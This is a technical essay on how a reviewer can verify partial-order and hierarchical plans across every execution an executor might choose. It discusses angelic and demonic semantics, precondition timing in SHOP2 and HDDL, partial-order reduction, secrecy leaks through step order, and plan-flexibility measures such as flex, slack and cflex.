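The last row could mislead a reviewer, because a task with no mandatory preconditions can still be impossible. On-site inflation needs ordinary wheels in storage, and fetching needs a ready-inflated set. The methods share no requirement, so the task has no mandatory preconditions, but it cannot be done if storage contains neither kind of wheel. Mandatory preconditions are necessary for a task to succeed, but meeting all of them may not be sufficient.

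"Guaranteed" also covers only the ways of carrying out the task that can finish. If there are no ready-inflated sets and the executor chooses fetching anyway, the wheels won't arrive, but "wheels at station 2" still counts as a guaranteed effect. The list of possible effects may combine effects that never occur together. For example, it includes using up the compressed air and using up the ready-inflated set, although the factory only ever does one of these.

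Computing these conditions exactly is as hard as planning. *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks* (Olz, Lodemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a polynomial-time approximation that ignores whether the steps can run. For example, if the wheel task had a third, badly written method that returns the hand pump to storage and then tries to inflate the wheels with it at station 1, the exact calculation would exclude that method because it can never finish. The approximation would include it, so "wheels at station 2" would no longer count as guaranteed.

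The approximation may miss guaranteed effects and list possible effects that can't happen. Both errors are on the safe side for a reviewer. The inferred conditions have proved useful for search, and a planner that used them won every total-order track at the 2023 International Planning Competition.

In other hierarchical planners, the modeler must declare what each abstract task requires and achieves. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) discusses "legality criteria" that a method must meet to implement what was declared for its task. Such declarations are closer to what a reviewer wants to approve, but they are only as reliable as the check that every method meets them.

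Even correct summaries of individual tasks may not show whether the tasks work together. Suppose the air container starts full and the plan has one more step, using compressed air to blow dust off the chassis after the wheels are ready. Emptying the container is not one of the wheel task's guaranteed effects, so the plan looks valid. But if the executor inflates the tyres on site, no air will be left for the dusting.

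De Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017) deal with a similar problem in an addendum to *Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*. A plan made of abstract tasks can look like a solution even when side effects of the methods make a conflict unavoidable. De Silva and colleagues therefore look for a complete decomposition that works and discard the abstract plan if they can't find one. The dusting plan would pass this test, because fetching a ready-inflated set leaves the air in the container.

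### When one good choice is enough

Whether to approve the dusting plan depends on who chooses the method. The plan is fine if the executor will look ahead and fetch the wheels, but not if the executor may use either method.

Computer scientists call an open choice angelic if they assume that someone will settle it in whatever way leads to success, and demonic if the plan has to work however it is settled. HTN planning usually treats choices as angelic, including the choice of order. Behnke and colleagues count a network of primitive tasks as executable if at least one linearization can run. Robby's two errands would therefore count as executable, although only two of their twenty orders work. Bäckström's definition of a valid partial-order plan is demonic, since it requires every order to work.

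The downward refinement property, a well-known guarantee about abstract plans, is also angelic. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) studies hierarchies in which the planner first ignores some preconditions and then adds steps to meet them. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, every abstract solution can be developed into a detailed one. A planner can then commit to an abstract solution without having to go back and try another.

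This property guarantees that at least one way of filling in the details works, but not that all of them do. Even so, Bacchus and Yang write in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving* that it is "not often met in practice". In their experiments, abstraction made search more efficient only when most abstract solutions could be refined, and sometimes made it slower when they couldn't. But they found conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check in polynomial time.

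The angelic semantics of Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2007) describes an abstract plan by its reachable set, which is the set of all states in which the plan could end under some choice of methods. The exact set is hard to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones, while the pessimistic set contains only reachable states but may omit some. If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the planner can commit to the plan, because some choice of methods will succeed. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan. Otherwise, it has to work out more of the plan's details.

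A reviewer can use the same two sets to ask whether every choice succeeds, but they then play different roles:

| Finding | Does some choice succeed? | Does every choice succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| The pessimistic set contains an acceptable state | Yes | Unknown |
| The pessimistic set contains an unacceptable state | Unknown | No |
| The optimistic set contains no acceptable states | No | No |
| The optimistic set contains only acceptable states | Yes, if any run can finish | Yes, if no choice gets stuck |

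The condition in the bottom right cell matters because a run that gets stuck never reaches a final state. In the dusting plan, on-site inflation prevents the dusting step from running, so the reachable set contains only states with a clean chassis. A reviewer who looked only at final states would approve the plan. Approval therefore requires checking both that every final state is acceptable and that no permitted choice leaves the executor unable to continue.

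Olz and colleagues point out that Marthi and colleagues didn't explain how to construct or verify their approximations, and suggest that inferred preconditions and effects could help. Guaranteed effects seem particularly useful to a reviewer. If a task runs without interruption, it can only end in a state where all its guaranteed effects hold, so the set of such states is an optimistic set. A reviewer can use this kind of set to show that every final state is acceptable, and the polynomial-time approximation can supply it.

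Any guarantee of this kind covers only the methods in the model. The algorithm in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018), which builds on angelic semantics, returns a plan at least as good as any other refinement of the initial task, but not necessarily as good as plans the hierarchy can't express.

The angelic view suits a planner that will make the remaining choices itself, because it can refuse to return a plan until it has found choices that work. A reviewer who hands those choices to a separate executor needs the demonic view, unless the reviewer has good reason to expect the executor to choose well. To choose well in the dusting plan, the executor would have to know that a later step needs the air, and care about that step. If the reviewer also wanted to keep the ready-inflated set for an urgent order, but this wasn't in the plan, even a careful executor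 would choose the wrong method.

The simplest solution is to remove the methods that cause trouble. If a method causes trouble only sometimes, the reviewer could instead ask for a condition on its use.

### When a method's condition must hold

Many HTN planners let a method have its own precondition, which determines when the executor may use it. But planners differ on when the precondition must be true. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, illustrates the difference with a robot that has to ship an order and maintain its loading bay. The plan leaves the two tasks unordered. Maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. The shipping method loads and dispatches the order, and its precondition is that the bay is open.

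SHOP2, the successor to SHOP, requires a method's precondition to hold immediately before its first action. Once SHOP2 has checked the precondition and chosen the method, it must continue with that method until it has carried out an action, so nothing can close the bay in between.

HDDL, the language that the International Planning Competition uses for hierarchical problems, treats the check as a separate action that must come before the rest of the method, but other actions can come between it and the first real step. The robot may therefore check that the bay is open, close it for maintenance, load and dispatch the order through the closed bay, and then reopen it.

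In a more detailed version of the example, shipping has three actions, two of them in a fixed order, and maintenance has two. The five actions can interleave in 30 ways. For the same written plan, HDDL permits all 30, because the robot can make every check before it closes the bay, but SHOP2's rule permits only 19.

HDDL's rule permits every execution that SHOP2's rule permits, so a reviewer who has checked all the executions under HDDL's rule has also covered SHOP2's. But if the reviewer assumes SHOP2's rule and the executor follows HDDL's, the executor may choose any of 11 sequences that the reviewer thought the plan ruled out. Programs that verify finished runs differ in the same way, so two of them could give different results on whether the robot kept to its plan.

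The rules are equivalent when everything is totally ordered, because no unrelated action can come between the check and the first step. HDDL's designers chose the weaker rule because they saw no easy way to translate the stricter one into ordinary HTN planning. Oates found a translation that works for partially ordered plans and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The translation adds a lock to the model and splits each method into versions, one for each subtask that could supply its first action. Checking a method's precondition closes the lock, and the method's first action opens it. While the lock is closed, the only other steps allowed are precondition checks for smaller methods that start with the same action. Two extra facts are enough to represent the lock, however many methods the plan uses, and the translated problem is at most quadratically larger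 than the original. In the shipping example, the translated problem permits exactly the 19 sequences that SHOP2 does.

Methods that contain no actions need a further convention. In one of Oates's examples, a task has a precondition and two parts, the first of which turns out to require no action. SHOP2 checks the precondition when it removes the empty part. An unrelated action can then make the precondition false before the second part begins, even though that part contains the task's only action. The plan permits this run, although a log of it would seem to show a violation.

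Neither rule requires a method's precondition to stay true after the first action. Both SHOP2 and HDDL therefore permit the robot to load the order while the bay is open, close the bay, dispatch the order and then reopen the bay. A reviewer who wants the bay open throughout the shipment should ask for that condition on the dispatch action as well as on the method.

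## What a reviewer can establish about all permitted executions

A reviewer has to approve or reject a plan before the executor settles its open choices, so the reviewer can rely only on what is provable about every run the plan permits. A plan that passes the causal-link test reaches the goal in every order it permits. Other requirements need other proofs, some of them much harder.

### Counting what there is to check

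At any point between two steps of a run, the set of completed steps includes every prerequisite of each step in it. *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (2011) calls a set with this property a downset. In its diagrams, an arrow leads from one downset to another if adding a single step to the first gives the second. Each permitted sequence is then a path from the empty set to the set of all steps.

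In the wheel-fitting plan, the executor may have neither moved the wheels nor filled the air container, only moved the wheels, only filled the container, done both, or done both and inflated the tyres. These cases give five sets of completed steps. The chassis may or may not have arrived in each case, which makes ten sets before mounting. Mounting comes last and adds only the set of all five steps, for a total of 11. A fixed sequence of the same steps passes through six sets.

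The diagram also gives the number of sequences. The number of ways to reach a set is the sum of the numbers for the sets that lead directly to it:

| Steps completed | Possible sets, with the number of ways to reach each |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing (1) |
| 1 | Wheels (1); container (1); chassis (1) |
| 2 | Wheels and container (2); wheels and chassis (2); container and chassis (2) |
| 3 | Wheels, container and tyres (2); wheels, container and chassis (6) |
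| 4 | Everything except mounting (8) |
| 5 | Everything (8) |

Without ordering constraints, the number of possible sets of completed steps grows much more slowly than the number of sequences. A plan with ten steps allows 10! = 3,628,800 sequences but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets, because each step is either done or not done. A reviewer who can inspect sets instead of sequences saves a great deal of work, although a fixed sequence of ten steps has only 11 sets to inspect.

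For plans between these extremes, the numbers can be hard to compute. The survey *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023) reports that counting either the sequences or the sets is #P-complete, so a polynomial-time method for either would solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The standard way to count sequences works through the downsets, as in the table, and takes roughly 2ⁿ operations for *n* steps in the worst case. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2ⁿ* (2026) reduces this to roughly 1.791ⁿ, answering a question open since 2013.

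Inspecting sets of completed steps is enough only if each set corresponds to a single state of the world. This is true of the wheel-fitting plan but not of the tool store. Suppose one person has fetched and returned the drill, and the other has fetched the saw. The store is locked if returning the drill was the last step and unlocked if fetching the saw was, so a reviewer has to consider both states.

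### Bad states on the way to the goal

A chassis waiting at station 2 blocks a fire door. Suppose the factory allows this only after the tyres are full, when mounting can start immediately. In four of the plan's 11 sets, the chassis has arrived but the tyres are still flat. All eight sequences reach the goal, but six of them pass through at least one of these four sets.

The goal must hold only for the full set, whereas a ban on bad states must hold for all 11 sets. The causal-link test checks the goal and each step's preconditions. No step requires the fire door to be clear, so the plan passes the test even if the door is blocked at some point.

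A reviewer can sometimes restate a ban as a precondition, which the test does cover. If moving the chassis had "tyres full" as a precondition, the plan would fail the test until someone added a constraint that the tyres be inflated first. Only two sequences would then remain. But this works only for dangers that someone has thought of and can attach to a particular step.

Working out what a set of events can lead to, which researchers call temporal projection, is a different problem from checking that a plan is valid. Bäckström (1992), in *On the Computational Complexity of Planning and Story Understanding*, notes that others had suggested projection was the basic problem underlying plan validation and had shown that it is intractable even in severely restricted cases. But checking validity is fast for plans without conditional effects. A reviewer can therefore know that a plan is valid without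 knowing everything that might become true while it runs.

Bad states are often combinations of facts that are harmless separately. For example, flat tyres and a chassis at station 2 are each acceptable, but the reviewer needs to know whether they can occur together. If *n* processes run in parallel and each goes through *m* states, there can be as many as *m*ⁿ combinations. *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* (2020) describes a way to avoid listing them when the bad condition consists of one separate condition for each process. A program only has to find one state in each process that meets that process's condition, such that none of these states has to end before another begins.

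In the factory, the tyres stay flat until they are inflated, and the chassis stays at station 2 once it arrives. The plan doesn't require the tyres to be inflated before the chassis arrives, so the chassis can be at station 2 while the tyres are still flat. The reviewer can see this from the constraints without listing the 11 sets.

### When steps can fail

Steps can fail in practice, so a plan's chance of success may depend on the order in which they are executed. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time.

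Their partial-order plan has three digging steps and two building steps, and requires at least two digs before any attempt to build. It permits two different sequences of actions:

- dig, dig, dig, build, build, which succeeds with probability 0.65625; and
- dig, dig, build, dig, build, which succeeds with probability 0.671875.

The plan has six linearizations because it treats the digging steps as separate steps, and the building steps too. Four linearizations give the first sequence and two give the second, so the average probability of success is about 0.661. A reviewer who requires a probability of at least 0.66 would approve the plan if they judged it by its best order or by the average, but not if they judged it by its worst order.

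Littman and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether a plan beats a given threshold under each reading:

| What the reviewer judges | States listed one by one | Compact description of states |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | Polynomial time | PP-complete |
| The best order | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| The worst order | co-NP-complete | co-NP^PP-complete |
| The average over all orders | PP-complete | PP-complete |

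PP contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of the possible answers to a puzzle are correct. PP-complete problems are at least as hard as any problem in NP or co-NP. The classes with PP as an exponent add a search for the best or worst order to a PP-complete calculation. Planners normally describe the world compactly, by listing facts that may be true or false instead of every combination of them.

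Judging a plan by its best order makes sense if the executor will find and use that order. When someone supplies the order and the states are listed, the reviewer can calculate its chance of success in polynomial time. A reviewer could therefore ask the planner to name the order, but would then rely on the executor to follow it.

A reviewer who judges a plan by its worst permitted order doesn't have to trust the executor to choose a good one. But finding how the plan does in its worst order is co-NP-complete when the states are listed, as is checking plans with conditional effects. The reviewer can't check the sand castle plan by examining each precondition separately, because the effect of building depends on whether earlier digging succeeded.

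The hardness proof for the best order uses a plan made of pairs of steps. The order within each pair is open, and only the step that runs first counts, so an order amounts to a list of yes-or-no answers. Each run starts with a random choice of one of several requirements and succeeds if the answers meet it. An order is therefore certain to succeed only if its answers meet all the requirements, and deciding whether such answers exist is satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. The proof for the worst order reverses what counts as success.

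The average treats all linearizations as equally likely, a strong assumption that even an executor choosing at random may not satisfy. If the factory always picked at random among the steps it could do next, it would move the chassis first a third of the time, although only two of the eight sequences start that way. An executor that follows a fixed rule, such as doing the shortest step first, could be further from the average.

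All three readings also assume that the order doesn't depend on how earlier steps turn out. An executor that checks for a moat after two digs could build at once if there is one and dig again if there isn't. With Littman and colleagues' probabilities, this succeeds about 68.0% of the time, which is better than the best fixed order. An executor that did the opposite would succeed about 64.8% of the time, which is worse than the worst fixed order. Both executors would follow the plan, so the worst-order figure is a guaranteed minimum only if the executor doesn't react to what happens.

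### Checking one order on behalf of many

Model checking verifies a system by having a program explore the states the system can reach. When a system has several parts running in parallel, their steps can occur in an enormous number of orders. Partial-order reduction avoids exploring multiple orders whose differences don't affect the result.

*Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (2025) calls two actions independent if neither can enable or disable the other and their order doesn't affect the result. Two runs are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions can turn one into the other. If one run gets stuck or violates an assertion in the program, every equivalent run does too, so the model checker needs to check only one run from each group.

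Any two steps that the wheel-fitting plan leaves unordered are independent, so all eight sequences are equivalent, and checking one shows that the others also reach the goal. The tool store's six sequences fall into three groups of equivalent sequences, so three checks cover them all. In one group, the first person brings back the drill before the other fetches the saw. In another, the saw is back before anyone fetches the drill. In the third, which contains the remaining four sequences, both tools are out at once.

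Checking for bad states during execution requires smaller groups of sequences. *The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (Neele, Valmari and Willemse, 2019) describes methods that distinguish visible actions, which may change a fact mentioned in the requirement, from invisible ones. The reduction must preserve the order of visible actions. For the fire door, the visible actions are inflating the tyres and moving the chassis. The eight sequences form two groups, six that move the chassis before inflating the tyres and two that inflate the tyres first. Checking one sequence from each group shows that the first group is unsafe and the second is safe.

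A reviewer who uses such a tool also depends on the theory behind it. Neele and colleagues found an error in a long-cited proof about stubborn sets, one of the main forms of partial-order reduction. The proof correctly showed that the reduction preserves the order of visible actions, but wrongly concluded that it always preserves the sequence of changes in the facts. They gave a counterexample and repaired the theorem by strengthening one of its conditions. The error probably had little practical effect, because existing programs seem to use approximations that avoid the problem.

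The savings are also hard to predict. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-based Model Checkers* (2025) proves that no polynomial-time method can approximate the number of groups to within a subexponential factor unless P equals NP. Larger groups leave fewer runs to check, but finding a run from each may take more work. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (2026) discusses this trade-off for a method that treats runs as equivalent if every read gets its value from the same write, which is similar to grouping runs of a plan by which step supplies each condition.

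Planners also use partial-order reduction, but to find a best plan while ignoring some actions during search. *Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* (2011) adapts stubborn sets for this purpose. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) explains that such methods guarantee that at least one optimal plan survives the pruning. A reviewer can't use that guarantee to approve every execution a plan permits, because the discarded orders may include the dangerous ones.

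Someone monitoring a run can't rely on checking one representative order. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) points out that a model checker can be restricted to runs in which one independent action comes before another. But a monitor doesn't control the system, so it has to handle whichever order occurs.

### Plans with flexible timing

Flexible timing allows infinitely many possible runs, since an activity that may last 120 to 125 seconds could end at any moment in that range. *Analyzing Flexible Timeline-based Plans* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) verifies such plans by turning them into timed games, in which the executor controls some events and the environment controls the others, such as when an instrument finishes warming up.

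The model of the game is a set of timed game automata, which are state-transition diagrams with clocks. One of them, the observer, permanently enters an error state if the run breaks a rule. The program UPPAAL-TIGA searches for a strategy that completes the plan without triggering the error state. If none exists, it returns a counter-strategy for the environment, which shows the reviewer how the plan could fail.

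Cesta and colleagues tested this on plans for a simulated spacecraft that studies a planet, sends data to Earth and needs regular maintenance. The plans covered three to ten days and used up to two instruments. Each instrument activity lasted about two minutes, with up to ten seconds of flexibility. The slowest check took 8.2 seconds, for a ten-day plan with two instruments, ten seconds of flexibility and no control over when the instruments' activities ended. Checking the same plan without the flexibility took 6.4 seconds.

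They also checked requirements that the planner had treated as preferences rather than rules, such as having two to five orbits between maintenance periods. This added little to the checking time. A reviewer could check a requirement like keeping the fire door clear in the same way, if the model represents the door.

These checks establish that a plan is dynamically controllable, meaning that the executor has a strategy that always works and uses only what has happened so far. They don't establish that every permitted timing works. Suppose a plan lets the spacecraft start a transmission at any time in a ten-minute window, but the transmission can finish only if it starts in the first five minutes. The plan passes because the executor can choose to start early, even though half of the permitted starting times lead to failure. When the executor controls all the timing, a single successful run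 is enough for a plan to pass.

The check establishes that the executor can choose timings that make the plan succeed whatever the environment does. In the terms used for methods, it is demonic about the environment's choices and angelic about the executor's. A reviewer who trusts the check should therefore approve the executor's strategy as well as the plan. Lanzilli, Cesta and colleagues (2019) describe a tool that generates such a strategy while solving the game, so the executor could receive it with the approval. If the reviewer doesn't want to rely on the executor following the strategy, the model could in principle treat the executor's choices as uncontrollable too. The check would then have to cover every permitted timing, and fewer plans would pass.

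### Requirements on a whole set of runs

Each requirement so far is one that a single run either meets or breaks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls this a trace property. A system has a trace property if every run satisfies it, so removing runs can't violate it. If the executor uses only two of the eight approved sequences, every trace property that held for all eight still holds.

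A hyperproperty is a requirement on a system's set of possible executions as a whole. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit on the mean response time over all executions. A slow execution may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

The toy-car factory could have a similar requirement, that the chassis wait at station 2 for less than six time units on average before mounting begins. If the factory does one step at a time, the wait is between 0 and 10 time units, depending on the order. The average over the eight sequences is 5.25, which is below the limit. But an executor that always moves the chassis first also follows the plan, and its average wait is 10.

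Restricting a system to fewer of its permitted executions can also reveal a secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. A system that always outputs the secret bit does only things the original system could have done, yet it reveals the secret every time.

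When a plan leaves the order of steps open, the executor's choice of order can reveal information. Suppose two clerks each have to wipe a whiteboard and write "yes" or "no" on it. One writes whether the factory met its sales target, and the other writes the result of a coin toss. The plan leaves their order open, and a visitor sees only the final word. If the executor always sends the clerk with the coin first, the final word always shows whether the factory met its target. A reviewer who checked single runs would miss this, because the coin toss could also have produced the final word in each run.

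Computer scientists call a more specific version of a system a refinement if it does only what the original allowed. A refinement can reveal a secret that the original kept, which they call the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. The objection to the word is fair, but a reviewer who approved the whiteboard plan because it kept the secret would still have been misled.

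van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, study a case close to open ordering, in which a scheduler decides who acts next. They mostly consider schedulers whose decisions don't depend on what the person with the secret does. Even so, making the schedule more specific can destroy secrecy. For the definitions based on what an outsider can deduce, the only versions that survive are those that require the secret to stay safe even if the outsider learns the schedule. The whiteboard plan fails this requirement, since a visitor who knows that the coin toss came first can read the truth from the board.

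Leaks are even easier if the executor's choice can depend on the secret. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (2007) gives an example in which a scheduler reveals an anonymous sender by choosing whom the receiver interacts with next. In the factory, the executor could move the wheels first for export cars and the chassis first for all others. A competitor watching through the window would then learn which cars were for export. Partial-order reduction would not detect the leak if it treated the two orders as equivalent, which they are for building the car.

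Many formal definitions of secrecy do not account for this problem. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) argues that they assume an angelic scheduler, one that helps confuse an adversary. The scheduler may even need to know the secret to do so.

Some hyperproperties still hold after the executor settles the open choices. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are exactly the ones that remain true when runs are removed from the set. They include every safety hyperproperty, which is one that a finite set of partial runs can refute. One example is observational determinism, which requires runs that look the same to an outsider at the start to keep looking the same. Two runs that start out looking the same and later differ violate it, and removing runs can't create such a pair. The whiteboard plan already violates it because the board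 can show either word, so a reviewer who used this stricter requirement would have rejected the plan.

If a violation never involves more than a fixed number of runs, a checker can combine that many copies of the system and run an ordinary safety check on the combination. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages and algorithms since developed for a wider range of hyperproperties, including ones about knowledge and robustness.

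Another approach restricts how the executor may settle the choices. In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic require that, for every run of the refined system, the original has a run that looks the same to an observer and reveals at least as much. Their proof method requires the refined system to be able to match every move of the original, so in the whiteboard plan the executor would have to keep both orders possible.

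Keeping both orders possible may still not be enough, because Alur and colleagues' definition does not depend on probabilities. An executor that put the truth last 99 times out of 100 would satisfy the definition, and the visitor would nearly always be right to believe the board.

### What a fixed sequence leaves unknown

Requiring a fixed sequence gives a reviewer fewer states to inspect and makes the whiteboard problem easier to notice, because the reviewer can see which clerk goes last. But a fixed order doesn't determine what happens when steps can fail. Littman and colleagues found that, with a compact description of the world, calculating the chance of success is PP-complete even for one fixed sequence. Under the average reading, the calculation for an open order is in the same class.

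A fixed sequence may also fail more often because it can't respond to events. On the beach, the sequence "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. A plan that digs up to three times, but starts building as soon as there is a moat, succeeds with probability 0.46875 and uses fewer actions on average. When the fixed sequence fails, someone has to find another way to reach the goal, and nobody has checked that new plan unless it goes back to the reviewer. Approving one sequence instead of eight may therefore lead to unreviewed improvisation.

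This argument depends on the executor responding to what happens. If the executor chooses the order in advance, a partial-order plan can't have a better chance of success than its own best sequence. Responding to events makes the plan more resilient, but it also leaves the reviewer somewhat less certain, because the executor can do worse than the worst fixed order, as it could with the sand castle.

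The factory can also fix only part of the order. If it requires inflating to come before moving the chassis, two sequences remain, with seven possible sets of completed steps, compared with six in a fixed sequence. The chassis no longer arrives while the tyres are flat, and if the wheels are late, the factory can still fill the air container while it waits.

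## Measures of how much a plan leaves open

If the factory must inflate the tyres before moving the chassis, only two of the eight sequences for fitting the wheels remain. Anyone considering that change might want to measure how much freedom the executor would lose. Researchers have proposed several measures, mainly to give plan-loosening programs something to maximize. These measures often rank two plans in the same order, but each can mislead a reviewer in a different way.

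### Counting pairs of steps

For a plan with *n* steps, Muise and colleagues define flex, the share of step pairs left unordered, as

flex = 1 − |≺| / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

where |≺| is the number of ordered pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs altogether. A fixed sequence scores 0 and a plan without ordering constraints scores 1.

The five steps for fitting the wheels form ten pairs. The plan has four explicit ordering constraints, and these imply two more: moving the wheels and pressurizing must both come before mounting. This leaves four of the ten pairs unordered, so flex is 0.4.

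If the measure counted only stated constraints, a fixed sequence of five steps would get the same score as the looser plan, because it also needs only four, one between each step and the next. Flex scores from different papers may not be comparable, because some earlier work divided by *n*², which would give the wheel-fitting plan 0.76.

### Counting sequences

The number of linearizations more directly measures the executor's freedom to order the steps. The executor can easily find one linearization by repeatedly picking any step whose prerequisites are done, but counting them all is #P-complete, as Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991.

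The class #P contains problems of counting a puzzle's solutions, where each solution is quick to check. Counting linearizations belongs to this class because it is quick to check whether a sequence respects the constraints. It is also #P-complete, which means that a fast method for counting linearizations would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Brightwell and Winkler proved this by turning a logical formula into a collection of partial orders and showing how to use their linearization counts to work out how many ways there are to make the formula true.

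Flex takes only polynomial time to compute, so researchers use it as a stand-in for the number of linearizations. To test how well it works, Muise and colleagues generated 10,000 random partial orders of 20 steps, of which 8,959 were distinct. They built 100 for each target flex score, in increments of 0.01, by adding constraints until the order reached the target. They divided each order's number of linearizations by 20!, the number of possible sequences without constraints. The correlation between flex and the logarithm of this share was 0.991.

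This is good evidence that flex distinguishes tight plans from loose ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate two plans with similar scores. The number of linearizations can vary by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. If the logarithms of these counts were spread evenly over that range, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave a typical error of about a factor of five. A straight line fitted to the data also predicts too many linearizations for very tight plans and too few for very loose ones.

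All the plans in the test had 20 steps, and flex is a poor guide when plans differ in length. For example, two unordered steps have a flex of 1 but allow only two sequences, while the wheel-fitting plan has a flex of 0.4 and allows eight.

Even plans of the same length can have equal flex and different counts. Muise and colleagues give a pair of four-step plans with the same number of constraints, one with six linearizations and the other with five. Three constraints are enough to produce this difference:

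- If *a* must come before *b*, *c* and *d*, the last three can follow in any order, which gives six sequences.
- If *a* must come before *c*, and *b* before both *c* and *d*, there are five.

A plan with a chain of three steps and a fourth step that can go anywhere also has three ordered pairs, but it allows only four sequences. All three plans have a flex of 0.5.

The two measures can also rank plans differently. A reordering with the fewest possible constraints never has a lower flex than the best deordering of the same plan. But in three benchmark problems, Muise and colleagues found that the reordering had fewer linearizations than the deordering.

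### Counting slack

Say, Cire and Beck, in *Mathematical Programming Models for Optimizing Partial-Order Plan Flexibility*, borrow a different stand-in from scheduling. They add up each step's slack, which is how far it could move without delaying the end of the plan. For a step *a* with duration *d*, earliest start *est* and latest finish *lft*, this is

slack(*a*) = *lft*(*a*) − *est*(*a*) − *d*(*a*)

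Slack can be measured in plans without durations by giving every step one time unit and setting the plan's length to its number of steps. A step's slack is then the number of steps in the plan minus the number in the longest chain that passes through that step.

In the wheel-fitting plan, the longest chain through the chassis move has two steps, so the move has a slack of 3. The longest chain through each of the other four steps has three steps, so each has a slack of 2, and the plan's total is 11. The total would be 0 if the five steps were in a fixed sequence and 20 if they had no constraints.

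These figures slightly overstate how far steps can move. Mounting always comes last, so it can't move, yet it has a slack of 2. The formula counts only the longest chain before a step and leaves out the other steps that must also come first.

Say and colleagues proved that neither slack nor the number of ordered pairs is always the better guide. Their counterexamples compare plans that use the same steps to solve the same problem:

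| Plan | Ordered pairs | Total slack | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps: a chain of four beside a chain of two | 7 | 16 | 15 |
| The same six: two chains of three, with the middle of one before the end of the other | 8 | 18 | 16 |
| Five steps: a chain of three and two free steps | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| The same five: three steps before a fourth, and one of the three also before the fifth | 4 | 15 | 18 |

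In the first problem, only slack ranks the plan that allows more sequences higher, and in the second, only flex does.

Such disagreements seem fairly uncommon in practice. On benchmark problems where Say and colleagues could optimize both measures and count the resulting linearizations, the two measures gave the same number 83% of the time.

### Counting pairs that can overlap

Flex counts two steps as free even if they can't run at the same time. *Improving Execution Concurrency in Partial-Order Plans via Block-Substitution* (Noor and Siddiqui, 2024) therefore defines cflex as the share of step pairs that have neither an ordering nor a non-concurrency constraint between them, and so can run at the same time.

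In the tool store, four of the six pairs of steps are unordered, which gives a flex of 0.67. But the lock prevents one tool from being fetched while the other is being returned. That leaves only two pairs that can overlap, the two fetches and the two returns, so cflex is 0.33. Cflex is useful to a manager who wants the work done quickly, but it would mislead a reviewer who wants to know how many orders are possible, since all six remain open.

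The gap is larger in Noor and Siddiqui's example, where a lift has to take two passengers from the second floor to the third and another from the first to the second. Ordinary deordering leaves only 2 of the plan's 55 pairs unordered, because the two passengers who travel together can board and leave in either order. Both flex and cflex are about 0.04.

Block deordering then groups the steps of each trip into a block and lets the blocks run in either order. Flex rises to 0.47, but cflex doesn't change because one lift can't make both trips at once. If a second lift takes over one of the trips, cflex also rises to 0.47.

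The jump in flex overstates how much freedom the executor gains. The lift must finish one trip before starting the other, so the number of permitted sequences only doubles, from four to eight. If the steps of the two trips could mix freely, the same 26 unordered pairs would allow 840 sequences. A reviewer who sees a high flex score should therefore check whether the plan contains blocks.

### Networks of times

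Ordering constraints say nothing about how long the executor may wait between steps. A simple temporal network (STN) does. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) gives the standard definition, which comes from Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991). An STN consists of a set of time-points, such as the start or end of a step, and constraints of the form

*Y* − *X* ≤ δ

where *X* and *Y* are time-points and δ is a number. A schedule gives every time-point a value that satisfies all the constraints. One time-point usually stands for time 0, so that the others can have deadlines.

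An STN can represent the leaking air container, which stays full enough for only one time unit. Pressurizing takes five units, so if it starts at *P* and inflating starts at *I*, the constraints are *P* − *I* ≤ −5 and *I* − *P* ≤ 6. The first ensures that inflating starts only once the container is full, and the second that it starts before too much air has escaped.

Constraints can be added together to find limits that they imply but do not state. For example, if mounting must start within 10 units of the wheels' arrival, and inflating must start at least 4 units before mounting, then inflating must start within 6 units of the wheels' arrival. A shortest-path algorithm can find all such implied limits in time proportional to the cube of the number of time-points.

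The implied limits matter when an executor chooses times as it goes. If it checks only the two limits as written, it might start inflating 8 units after the wheels arrive, which would make mounting miss its deadline. An STN is dispatchable if an executor can choose times one by one, checking only the limits that directly link each event to those already past, and never leave a later event without a valid time. Any STN that has a valid schedule becomes dispatchable when all its implied limits are added.

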